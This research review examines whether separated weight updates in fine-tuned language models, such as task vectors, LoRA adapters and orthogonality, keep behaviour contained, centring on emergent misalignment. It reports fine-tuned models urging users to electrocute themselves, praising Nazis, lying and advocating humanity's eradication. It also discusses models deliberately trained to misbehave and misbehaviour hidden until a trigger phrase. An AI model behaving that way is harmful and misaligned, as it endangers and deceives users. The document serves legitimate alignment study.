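# Weight-Space Separation and Behavioral Containment in Narrowly Fine-Tuned Language Models

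## Narrow fine-tuning and the question of containment

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. A company might fine-tune a general chatbot on its own support tickets, while a safety researcher might fine-tune one on bad medical advice to see what else changes. The training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. This adjustment is often small relative to the model, easy to store separately, and easy to distinguish from the adjustments that other fine-tunes produce.

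In 2025, researchers fine-tuned a model on nothing but insecure computer code and got harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This result gives reason to doubt that a neat change in the weights makes an equally neat change in behavior. A model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, for example, may also change in other ways.

### Fine-tuning as arithmetic

The neatness is easiest to see in the notation of Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Write all of a model's weights as one long list, θ. Subtract the list before fine-tuning from the list after it, and the difference is the task vector:

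τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

Anyone with the original model and the task vector τ can compute θ(original) + λτ for any number λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and a negative value pushes the model away from what the fine-tuning taught. Adding several task vectors to the same original is the simplest form of merging, which combines separately fine-tuned models by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) describes merging as a standard tool for assembling multi-skill models with little compute.

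A full task vector is as long as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a far more compact form. Their method freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it, B and A, whose product is the change. If x is the vector arriving at that point in the network and h the vector leaving it, then

h = W₀x + BAx

The inner dimension of B and A is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the change can act in. For a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide, as in GPT-3, a full update has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 pair has about 98,000. The trained pairs for the model's matrices together form a LoRA adapter. On GPT-3, LoRA reduced the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

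The vector x comes from the residual stream, a term used in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. The residual stream is the running vector that passes through them, one for each word or word-piece of the text. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. Every later layer can read that result, which stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Layers can also write to separate parts of the stream, so sharing it doesn't force everything to mix. But an adapter's contribution goes into the same stream as everything else, so it has no separate route to the output.

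### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code in *Emergent Misalignment*, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In each example, a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides insecure code that the user did not ask for, without any warning. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on prompts unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated the eradication of humanity. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also describes praise for Nazis and lies in response to simple factual questions. The training data contained no examples of such behavior. Broad misbehavior on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning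 on a narrow set of bad examples is now called emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misbehavior as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. The eight are open-ended prompts, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. The 6% is probably the fairer figure, since those 48 questions were fixed in advance. At that rate, the model still answered most unrelated questions acceptably. "Broad" therefore describes the range of subjects on which the misbehavior appears rather than its frequency.

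The experiment had two controls. One model was fine-tuned on secure code, and the other on similar insecure code that the user requested for a benign educational purpose, such as a security course. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither control produced the broad effect. The educational control matters more because its code is nearly identical to the code in the main experiment, and mainly the apparent intent differs. If this result holds up, neither fine-tuning itself nor exposure to insecure code is enough to spread misbehavior across subjects.

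The educational control holds up only partly. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, with 400 answers per fine-tuned model. The model without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers made up 1.8% to 5.2% of the insecure-code models' output and 4.5% to 8.0% of the educational models' output, which if anything reverses the original order. Dubiński and colleagues also found that a model trained on the educational data misbehaves when prompts contain cues from its training. The control therefore supports the claim that intent matters in GPT-4o on ordinary questions, but it would be rash to generalize further.

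### Model organisms and the scoring rule

Models fine-tuned on insecure code often produced muddled text, and the effect was hard to get in small models. In 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues built cleaner "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehavior. The term is borrowed from biology, where fruit flies and mice are model organisms. They used three new datasets of harmful text, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The resulting models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for earlier ones. The effect appeared in three model families and in models as small as half a billion parameters. It also appeared with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the lowest rank a LoRA update can have.

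The organisms are useful because one adapter produces two behaviors that researchers can score separately. Zhou and Rodolà call misaligned answers to in-domain questions (medical ones, say) the trained capability, and misaligned answers to general questions the emergent capability. The base models scored zero on both, so any misalignment measured with the adapter in place comes from the adapter.

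Most of these studies use the same scoring rule. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. The coherence threshold keeps nonsensical answers from being counted as misaligned.

The rule can give very different misalignment rates for the same answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical answers under different judges, and with thresholds that either included or excluded the boundary value. The rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The treatment of the boundary can matter because judges may use few distinct scores. Nadaf found that one judge model used only about ten alignment scores, so many answers could fall exactly on a cutoff. A rate of 6% in one study and 10% in another may therefore reflect no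 difference between the models. Comparisons within a study, with one judge and one set of questions, are much safer.

### What containment means

Containment holds when a fine-tuned model shows the trained misbehavior in the training domain and behaves like a suitable reference model outside it.

Where the domain's boundary lies is partly a judgment call. Domingues and colleagues count misalignment as emergent only if both the prompt and the harmful content fall outside the domain. This excludes bad medical advice from a medical fine-tune. They also exclude requests for malware when the training data was insecure code, because malware is too close to the training subject to be good evidence of spread. Containment is stricter because it also fails when a prompt from outside the domain draws harmful content from inside it. Suppose a user says that they are bored, and a medically fine-tuned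 model suggests a dangerous dose of a drug where the reference model would have suggested a walk. The medical content keeps this from counting as emergent misalignment, but it is still a containment failure.

The reference model can be either the original model or a harmless fine-tune of the same form. Using only the original attributes every side effect of fine-tuning to the bad content. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the judge still marked 5.88% of coherent answers as misaligned. A harmful fine-tune with the same score would look like a leak if compared only with the original. Harmless data doesn't always have this effect, though. Domingues and colleagues trained controls on the same prompts as their harmful fine-tunes, with good answers in place of bad ones, and measured almost no misalignment. The more closely the two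 fine-tunes match, the better the comparison isolates the effect of the harmful answers.

A test of containment has to confirm that the model still gives bad medical advice, as well as check its behavior on other subjects. An untouched base model that gives no bad advice on any subject would pass every test outside medicine, even though it has no misbehavior to contain. So would a model whose fine-tuning had no effect.

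Containment also differs from suppression. A suppressed misbehavior does not appear on ordinary questions, but the model can still produce it outside the training domain under some other condition, such as a cue in the prompt. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) uses "containment" for broad misbehavior that stays hidden until a trigger phrase appears. Under the definition above, that is suppression, because the trigger can elicit harmful answers on any subject.

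### The case for inferring containment from separation

Decent evidence supports the inference from separated weights to contained behavior. Ilharco and colleagues compared task vectors from eight image-classification tasks and found most pairs close to orthogonal, meaning that they point in nearly unrelated directions. The vectors were more similar among tasks that involve reading digits and between two satellite-imagery tasks, so the geometry seemed to track what the tasks had in common.

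The vectors also behaved like separate parts. Adding two of them to one model preserved, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialized models. Subtracting a vector reduced an unwanted behavior. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The toxic share of its output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity on ordinary text (lower means better prediction) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing, which strongly suggests that the toxicity was tied to a particular direction in weight space.

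Later work has built on this picture. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task vector as a compact representation of a capability, and notes that adding such vectors assumes roughly orthogonal subspaces. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) trains the updates to be orthogonal to reduce interference directly. The combined argument is that if the weight change behind some bad medical advice is low-rank, points away from every other known change, and can be removed without damaging anything else, the simplest explanation is that it has only one function. A behavior whose weight change is cleanly separate should therefore be compartmentalized too.

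That is an inference to the best explanation, and some readers have treated it less cautiously than Ilharco and colleagues, who only "speculate" that near-orthogonality lets task vectors combine with little interference. Their tables give some grounds for caution. Before the subtraction, the GPT-2 model fine-tuned on toxic comments produced toxic text 57% of the time, yet its perplexity on ordinary text was 16.6, almost the same as the original's. A control measure can therefore barely change while the model's writing changes drastically. The effects of fine-tuning also spread beyond the task in one of the image models, where fine-tuning on a single task lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, from 63.4% to 48.2% on average.

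Standard fine-tuning rewards a model for doing well on the task it is trained on and, as *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) points out, does not explicitly constrain how the update changes its predictions on other tasks. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) make the general point in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* that a task vector is an object in weight space, while people judge success by behavior, and the two geometries need not agree. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) gave the behavioral property a separate name, weight disentanglement, and treated it as something to measure.

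### A separate file with general effects

The simplest difficulty does not depend on geometry. A LoRA adapter is about as separate as a weight change can be, since it is a file that an operator can load, unload, or share without changing the original weights. Hu and colleagues point out that even after someone merges the adapter into the model, subtracting the update BA recovers the original weights W₀. The model organisms of Turner and colleagues therefore pass any test of clean removal.

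With the adapter loaded, the released model organisms misbehave on many subjects. Nadaf measured one of them at about 28% misaligned, averaged over 83 groups of questions. Unloading the adapter stops this immediately, which is a real safety benefit, but containment concerns how broadly the adapter affects behavior while it is loaded.

In the formula h = W₀x + BAx, the adapter multiplies every input that reaches the layer, whether the prompt is about chest pain or a dinner party. The formula has no term that turns the adapter off for unrelated subjects. An operator could load the medical adapter only for medical questions, but the containment would then come from the operator's switch, not from the weights.

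An adapter could still have weights that make it act only on certain inputs. In a rank-1 adapter, A is a single row, a, and B is a single column, b, so the update is the fixed vector b multiplied by the number a·x, which depends on the input. If a·x were close to zero for everything except medical text, the adapter would do almost nothing elsewhere, and the misbehavior would be confined to medical text. But Turner and colleagues got broad misalignment from a single rank-1 adapter, so in their model a·x must have been far enough from zero on unrelated prompts to change the answers.

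An adapter has the same effect on the model's behavior whether it is kept in a separate, removable file or merged into the base weights. The merged layer computes (W₀ + BA)x, which equals the unmerged layer's output, W₀x + BAx, for every input x. Rounding aside, the two versions therefore assign the same probabilities to every answer on every subject.

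## What separation between weight updates measures

Whether a rank-1 adapter acts on a prompt depends on a·x, the dot product of the adapter's weight vector a and the input x. Most measurements of separation compare weight changes without considering the input, so two changes can look unrelated even when they have the same effect on a prompt. Researchers also use "separate" to describe at least four different findings, some of which bear on behavior much more directly than others.

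### Four meanings of "separate"

The most common measurement is the cosine between two task vectors:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = τ₁ᵀτ₂ / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

The numerator is the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are orthogonal. In a model with a billion weights, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.00003, so two updates should be roughly orthogonal unless something makes them align. A high cosine, as with the digit-reading tasks that Ilharco and colleagues compared, is therefore much stronger evidence than a low one.

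Disjoint parameters are a stricter form of separation. Two fine-tunes may change different weights, or confine their changes to subspaces that don't overlap. Updates that change different weights have a cosine of exactly zero, but they can still have the same effect on the model's output. For example, if one fine-tune of the toy model f(x) = (w₁ + w₂)x adds 1 to w₁ and another adds 1 to w₂, both increase the output by x for every input x.

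Clean addition and removal means that an operator can add a task vector without hurting performance on other tasks, or subtract it to get the original model back. Subtracting the medical adapter does restore the original model, but the adapter's effects on behavior are not contained.

Weight disentanglement concerns the inputs on which each task vector changes the model's outputs. It is the form of separation closest to behavioral containment, so its exact definition matters.

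### Weight disentanglement and its error measure

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues start with a set of tasks. Each task t has a task vector τₜ and a domain Dₜ, the set of inputs that belong to it, and no input belongs to two domains. Write θ₀ for the original weights and αₜ for the strength at which someone adds each vector. The model is weight disentangled if, over some range of strengths, two conditions hold:

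f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for every x in Dₜ

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀) for every x outside all the domains

If the first condition holds, a model with both the medical and financial vectors added answers a medical question exactly as the medical model would. If the second holds, it answers a question about a dinner party exactly as the original model would.

The second condition is a containment claim. If both conditions held for a medical vector, setting every other strength to zero would give a medical model that matches the original on every non-medical input. This is stricter than containment, which can use a harmless fine-tune as the reference model and so permits the small shifts that any fine-tuning causes.

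The definition also fits text less well than images. A photograph of a car doesn't belong in a dataset of handwritten digits, but a question about skipping insulin to save money could belong in either a medical or a financial dataset.

Perfect disentanglement is an ideal, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a model falls short of it. For two tasks, their disentanglement error is

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ E_{x∼μₜ} [ dist( f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ) ]

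The sum runs over t = 1 and t = 2, μₜ is the distribution of inputs for task t, and E is the average over those inputs. The distance is 1 if the single-task model and the merged model predict different labels, and 0 if they agree. The team estimated this error for CLIP, an image model, using 2,048 test images per dataset and a grid of 400 combinations of strengths between −3 and 3. The error was small near the original weights and grew once both strengths exceeded 1.

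That calculation uses only images from the two tasks. It omits the condition on inputs outside all the domains, so a model can violate that condition badly and still have an error of zero.

The special case α₂ = 0 does test containment. The term for task 2 then compares, on task 2's inputs, the original model with one that has only τ₁ added. If τ₁ is a medical vector and τ₂ a financial one, a low error on this term would mean that the medical vector barely changes financial answers. This is evidence of containment, but it covers only one other domain and not unrelated questions, such as those about dinner parties.

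Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did use outside inputs in another experiment. They subtracted task vectors to make models forget tasks, with ImageNet as the control. For the smallest model, average accuracy on the forgotten task fell from 48.4% to 24.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 60.7%. But they had chosen the strength of each subtraction so that the model kept at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy, which partly explains the small loss. The much larger ImageNet losses that Ilharco and colleagues saw after ordinary fine-tuning are also hard to reconcile with general localization.

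Later definitions keep both the condition and the gap in how it is measured. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, describes directions in weight space as tied to localized, task-specific areas of the model's function. Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025), in *DivMerge*, apply the definition to language models. They choose merging strengths that keep the merged model's output probabilities close to each specialist's on that specialist's inputs. They prove that the total discrepancy can reach zero only if the merge is disentangled "on the merged tasks." That qualification is correct, but it means the result does not cover any other prompts.

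*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* assumes that no task vector should affect an input outside the tasks, because processing such an input should ideally not rely on any task's specialized features. This assumption is in dispute for models with emergent misalignment.

### Two orthogonal updates with the same side effect

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, small enough to check by hand. Suppose that one layer of a model receives three numbers. The first is present in every request for advice, the second marks medical content, and the third marks financial content. Three inputs are enough:

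- medical: (1, 2, 0)
- financial: (1, 0, 2)
- general: (1, 0, 0)

A medical fine-tune adds the rank-1 update uv₁ᵀ, and a financial fine-tune adds uv₂ᵀ, with

v₁ = (1, 1, −½) and v₂ = (1, −½, 1)

Let u be a direction that makes answers more harmful. As in any rank-1 adapter, v·x sets how strongly the update adds u to the residual stream.

The two updates are orthogonal, since v₁·v₂ = 1 − ½ − ½ = 0. On the medical input, v₁ gives 1 + 2 = 3 and v₂ gives 1 − 1 = 0. On the financial input, v₁ gives 0 and v₂ gives 3. By the usual standards this separation is ideal, because the cosine is zero and neither update changes the score in the other's domain. The disentanglement error is therefore also zero at every combination of strengths.

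On the general input, however, both updates score 1. Each adds the harmful direction when the model answers a question unrelated to medicine or finance, and a model with both updates adds it at strength 2. The effect on the answer depends on the later layers. A strength of 1 might make the answer harmful or might be too weak to matter, and neither the cosine nor the disentanglement error would show which.

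The updates would be contained if the medical one were (0, 1.5, 0) and the financial one were (0, 0, 1.5). These have the same length as v₁ and v₂, the same scores on their own domains, and the same cosine of zero, but they score zero on the general input. The table compares them with two other pairs that fit the same data.

| Medical and financial vectors | Own domain | Other domain | General input | Cosine |
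|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −½) and (1, −½, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1.5) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 1.2, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1.2) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 1.25, −0.25) and (0.5, −0.25, 1.25) | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The vector (0.6, 1.2, 0) is the shortest one that scores 3 on the medical input, and it leaks. The shared first number adds to the medical score, so a vector that uses it can be shorter than one that relies on the medical number alone. Training that favored small updates would produce this vector, and real training often favors broad solutions too.

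The last row adds a requirement that the medical update have no effect on the financial input. The shortest vector that meets both requirements is (0.5, 1.25, −0.25), which still scores 0.5 on the general input. Its negative third number cancels its effect on the financial input but not on the general input, whose third number is zero. So even explicit training against interference with one other task need not produce containment. The cosines don't predict leakage either, since the pair with a cosine of −0.2 leaks less than one of the pairs with a cosine of zero and more than the other.

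The same loophole is open to any pair of rank-1 updates. The inner product of u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ, treated as long lists of weights, is

(u₁·u₂)(v₁·v₂)

The product is zero if either factor is zero. Two updates can therefore be orthogonal because they respond to different features of the input, even if they write the same thing, or because they write different things, even if both respond to every prompt.

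### From weights to outputs

The general version of this argument uses the Jacobian, J(x). This is a table with one row for each of the model's outputs and one column for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which that output changes with that weight on input x. For a small update τ,

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ

To a first approximation, then, J(x)τ is the update's whole effect on that input. Its squared size is τᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)τ. The extent to which two updates push the outputs in the same direction is

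τ₁ᵀ J(x)ᵀJ(x) τ₂

The ordinary inner product, τ₁ᵀτ₂, leaves out the matrix J(x)ᵀJ(x) that appears in τ₁ᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)τ₂. The two products would agree up to a nonzero constant factor for all pairs of updates only if that matrix scaled every direction in weight space equally. This is impossible on a single input when a model has more weights than outputs, because some weight changes have no first-order effect on the output for that input.

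In the illustration, if u has length 1 and we treat what the layer writes as the output, the overlap is 1 × 1 = 1 on the general input and 3 × 0 = 0 on the medical input. Both calculations use the same weights.

Containment is a property of a single update. To first order, a medical update τ is contained if J(x)τ is close to zero for inputs x outside medicine, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. Showing that τ is orthogonal to any number of other task vectors does not establish whether this condition holds.

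Containment does not require orthogonality either, because two updates can have a high cosine without sharing behavior. If the three-number inputs gain a fourth number that is always zero, and the contained pair is extended to (0, 1.5, 0, 10) and (0, 0, 1.5, 10), the pair's cosine becomes 0.98, but neither update's behavior changes on any input. The example is contrived, since a weight that affects nothing gets no gradient in ordinary training.

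Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) build a training method on this product in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*. They average J(x)ᵀJ(x) over one task's inputs to get a matrix G, then penalize each other task vector τ by τᵀGτ, the average squared change it would cause in the model's outputs on those inputs. G has a row and a column for every weight, so they use a compressed approximation, which they can share without sharing the task's data.

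With the penalty, each task vector's measured effect moved toward zero on inputs from other tasks. The contrast between a vector's own inputs and the others was much less clear without it. This is decent evidence that training can localize an update if the objective is designed to do so. Porrello and colleagues conclude that each vector influences the output only on its own training distribution. That goes further than their test, because the outside inputs came from the other tasks in the collection, much as in the disentanglement error, and the penalty already targets effects on other tasks.

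*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* shows that τⱼᵀJ(x) must be zero on task t's inputs for task j not to interfere with task t. (Its Jacobian has weights as rows rather than columns.) It then argues that J(x) points roughly along τₜ on those inputs, so the cosine between the two task vectors can stand in for the cosine between τⱼ and the Jacobian. That is plausible for task t, because fine-tuning builds τₜ out of gradients on task t's inputs. But an input unrelated to either task, such as a question about a dinner party, contributed no gradients to either vector, so there is no similar reason for the substitution to work there.

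If two capabilities do share an effect, making their weight updates orthogonal cannot remove it for free. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) proves a version of this for merging methods that project updates onto selected directions. It measures overlap with a behavior-aware inner product, of which the Jacobian product is a natural example. Let γ be the overlap between two capability directions, each scaled to length 1 in that measure, and suppose that the projection changes each direction by at most a fraction ε. The overlap that remains is then at least

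γ − (2ε + ε²)

With an overlap of 0.5 and a distortion of 10%, an overlap of at least 0.29 remains. Reducing it to zero requires changing or discarding part of what at least one of the updates does.

The Jacobian also has limits, because it describes only the first-order effect of a weight update. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether that was enough for CLIP by applying ordinary task vectors to a linearized copy of the model. Merged accuracy on eight tasks fell from 71.4% to 57.1% for the smallest model, so the higher-order effects mattered. A small J(x)τ is therefore useful for screening, but running the fine-tuned model on x is the better test.

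Experiments on language models confirm that the effect of combining updates depends on the input. Zhu and colleagues added pairs of task vectors to Qwen2.5 and Llama models at various strengths. They predicted the merged model's next-word scores by adding the changes each vector caused alone, then measured how far the actual output probabilities were from the prediction. They divided this gap by how far the merged model moved overall from the original to get an interaction ratio.

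In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ratio for code and safety vectors exceeded the ratio for code and math vectors by 6.0 percentage points on code prompts and by 7.6 on general instructions. On math prompts the gap was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had rescaled all vectors to the same length, so differences in length cannot explain the result. A single number computed from the weights cannot capture this variation, because it would be the same for all three kinds of prompt.

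Zhu and colleagues also tried to predict the interactions from the weights, but static summaries of the weights failed on held-out pairs. At half a billion parameters, their clustering test found no structure among the task vectors, yet the gap on code prompts was 6.2 points. One result favors a geometric view. Random directions of matching length were almost perfectly additive, with ratios of 0.1% to 0.5%, so trained vectors interact through something more specific than their length.

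Additivity is still a different property from containment. In the illustration, the two leaking updates add exactly, with strengths of 1 and 1 making 2. The interaction ratio would correctly be zero, even though both updates write the harmful direction on a general question.

### The same function with a different cosine

The cosine also depends on an arbitrary choice about how to represent the model as weights. A transformer's attention heads carry information from one word's position to another's. Each head has a value matrix V, which extracts the information to carry, and an output matrix O, which writes it into the residual stream. Nothing nonlinear happens between the two, so the head's output depends on V and O only through their product, OV. Doubling every entry of V and halving every entry of O leaves this product, and therefore the model's answer to every prompt, unchanged.

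The task vectors do change. For example, a simplified head with one value weight and one output weight, both equal to 3, multiplies its input by 9. If one fine-tune adds (1, 1) to this pair of weights and another adds (1, −1), the updates are orthogonal. The first fine-tuned head multiplies its input by 4 × 4 = 16, the second by 4 × 2 = 8, and a head with both updates by 5 × 3 = 15.

Now rewrite the head with a value weight of 6 and an output weight of 1.5. The same two fine-tuned heads now correspond to updates of (2, ½) and (2, −½). The products are still 16, 8 and 15, so the original, both fine-tunes and their merge all behave as before. But the cosine between the updates is

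(4 − ¼) / (4 + ¼) ≈ 0.88

Halving the value weight and doubling the output weight instead gives a cosine of −0.88. More extreme factors can bring the cosine arbitrarily close to 1 or −1.

By contrast, the rewriting does not change J(x)τ. In both versions, the first-order effects of the two updates are 6x and 0. (The true changes are 7x and −x, and the difference is the second-order part.) Any measurement meant to describe behavior should stay the same under the rewriting, but the cosine changes.

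In practice, researchers compare fine-tunes of one released model, so all the updates use the same parameterization. This makes their cosines comparable with each other, and it may be why updates for related tasks so often look similar. But a cosine of zero still has no special meaning, because two updates that are orthogonal in the released model would not be orthogonal in a differently parameterized version that answers every prompt identically.

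### Adapters forced to be orthogonal

In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether strictly imposing orthogonality between adapters visibly helps keep their effects apart. They trained one LoRA adapter for each of 30 concepts on SDXL, a text-to-image model, then combined the adapters in pairs to generate images containing both concepts. They generated four images for each of the 435 pairs, or 1,740 images per merging method.

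The method enforces orthogonality with random masks. In each layer, it restricts the first adapter to a random half of the output coordinates and the second to the other half, then doubles the surviving values to keep their expected size the same. This makes the inner product of the two outputs exactly zero. The masks don't change the trained weights, but blocking an output coordinate has the same effect as setting a row of the adapter's weight matrix to zero. While the masks are in place, the adapters therefore also act through disjoint sets of weights.

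Masking half of each adapter's output could change the images whether or not the remaining halves overlap. As a control, Zhang and colleagues also tested independent random masks, which removed the same amount without making the adapters orthogonal. Five participants compared the methods in pairs and chose the image that better represented both concepts, with a majority vote deciding each comparison. Orthogonal masks beat independent masks in 52.7% of comparisons, which is close to chance. Adding the adapters without masks beat the orthogonal method in 81.3% of comparisons.

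The preference for simple addition probably reflects image quality, which both kinds of mask reduced. An automatic measure of semantic similarity gave about 0.91 to 0.93 for every pair of methods, so the pictures' content hardly differed. The near-tie between the masked methods is more relevant here, because they differ only in orthogonality. But the experiment tested pictures of two concepts at once, not whether an adapter affects pictures of neither concept. It is good evidence that orthogonality does not automatically separate meanings, but only indirect evidence about misbehavior in language models.

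### Evidence that orthogonality helps merging

Other experiments have found benefits. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight update to be orthogonal to one another. In practice, this also made different tasks' vectors more orthogonal. On the largest CLIP model, the merged model's average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 84.1% to 88.2%. Accuracy improved for all four types of fine-tuning and all three model sizes tested.

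Their second measure, normalized accuracy, calls for more caution. It divides the merged model's accuracy by that of the single-task models, and it rose from 89% to 100%, which the researchers read as a near-total absence of interference. But part of that rise comes from weaker single-task models. Dividing the merged accuracies by the normalized ones implies that the single-task models averaged roughly 94% without the penalty and 88% with it. The penalty also restricts both the size and the angles of the updates, and smaller updates would interfere less anyway, so orthogonality may not explain all of the real gain in merged accuracy.

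*Decouple and Orthogonalize* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes existing LoRA adapters more orthogonal after training, without using any data. Compared with plain addition, the full method raised average merged accuracy from 74.1% to 77.9% on eight vision tasks and from 77.4% to 80.9% on eight language tasks. The method also handles the size and direction of each update separately, so these gains can't be attributed to orthogonality alone. In a further test that comes closer to isolating its effect, merged accuracy rose as the adapters became more orthogonal, while each adapter's accuracy on its own task stayed about the same.

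Some of the more successful geometric predictors contain information about inputs. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) relates the forgetting of earlier tasks to the angle between the tasks' gradient subspaces. Gradients are computed by running the model on each task's data, so they already include part of the Jacobian. The paper also found that forcing updates to be orthogonal adds little when the tasks are already nearly orthogonal.

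*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) attributes interference almost entirely to whether two adapters' subspaces and high-Fisher directions collide. High-Fisher directions are the directions in weight space to which the model's output probabilities are most sensitive. A LoRA adapter settles into its subspace within the first 10% of training, while its size keeps growing severalfold, so a bad merge can be predicted early. This is the strongest case for geometry among these results, and it depends on knowing which directions matter to the output.

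Plain angles have worked less well on language models. In *PermDoRA* (2026), small improvements in cosine or orthogonality did not improve the merging of adapters for question domains such as art, geography and history. *PermDoRA* suggests that adapters interfere through shared nonlinear representations, which angles between weights do not capture. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) examined two LoRA updates whose cosine was small in most layers but increased toward the later ones. Merging them still caused traces of reasoning to leak into the output. Removing a conflicting direction before the merge could reduce the leakage more than removing a random one, so geometry was of some use, but the test was a small proof of concept.

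Orthogonality can help merging without supporting containment, because the two are tested differently. A merging benchmark scores the combined model on the tasks its component updates were trained on. The leaking pair v₁ and v₂ would score perfectly, with 3 on medical inputs, 3 on financial inputs and no interference. The benchmark would not include the general input.

The subtraction experiments come closest to filling that gap. Subtracting a task vector from the largest CLIP model, fine-tuned only in its attention layers, reduced accuracy on the unwanted task to 14.7% with the orthogonality penalty and 24.9% without it. The penalty thus made forgetting more thorough, while accuracy on outside images from ImageNet was 75.4% with it and 76.4% without it, although here too the researchers limited the subtraction to strengths that preserved 95% of ImageNet accuracy.

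## Why training tends to find the broad solution

A dataset of bad medical advice does not specify how the model should answer questions on other subjects. The data therefore fits both a narrow solution, in which the model gives bad advice only on medical questions, and a broad one, in which it gives bad advice on everything. Orthogonality to other task vectors does not favor either solution.

### Training a narrow solution

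Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained both kinds of solution in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared them in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

Mixing in good advice on other subjects, so that the data would rule out the broad solution, failed to confine the misbehavior to medical advice. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the mixture. At a dilution of 1 to 12, the general misbehavior disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so little misbehavior of any kind remained.

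A direct penalty on changes outside medicine worked better. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If two models assign probabilities p(w) and q(w) to each possible next word w, then

D(p‖q) = Σ_w p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) )

This is zero when the models agree exactly, and it grows as their predictions separate. The training objective becomes

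L(θ) = E_medical[ −log p_θ(bad answer | question) ] + β · E_other[ D ]

The medical term in the loss is the usual cross-entropy, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the bad medical answers. The other term is the average divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on text from other domains, weighted by β. GPT-4o produced this text by rewriting medical examples as close parallels about other subjects, such as finance, with both good and bad answers.

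The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general evaluation questions. At least as measured by those questions, a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned. How often broad misalignment appears after ordinary fine-tuning therefore depends on which solution training tends to reach.

Some models trained with a weaker penalty also scored 0% on the general questions, but they became broadly misaligned when the team scaled up the trained weights, which amounts to raising λ in θ₀ + λτ. Those models had learned the broad solution, but too weakly for it to show before scaling. Models trained with stronger penalties did not become broadly misaligned when scaled up, and the team used only these models in its comparisons.

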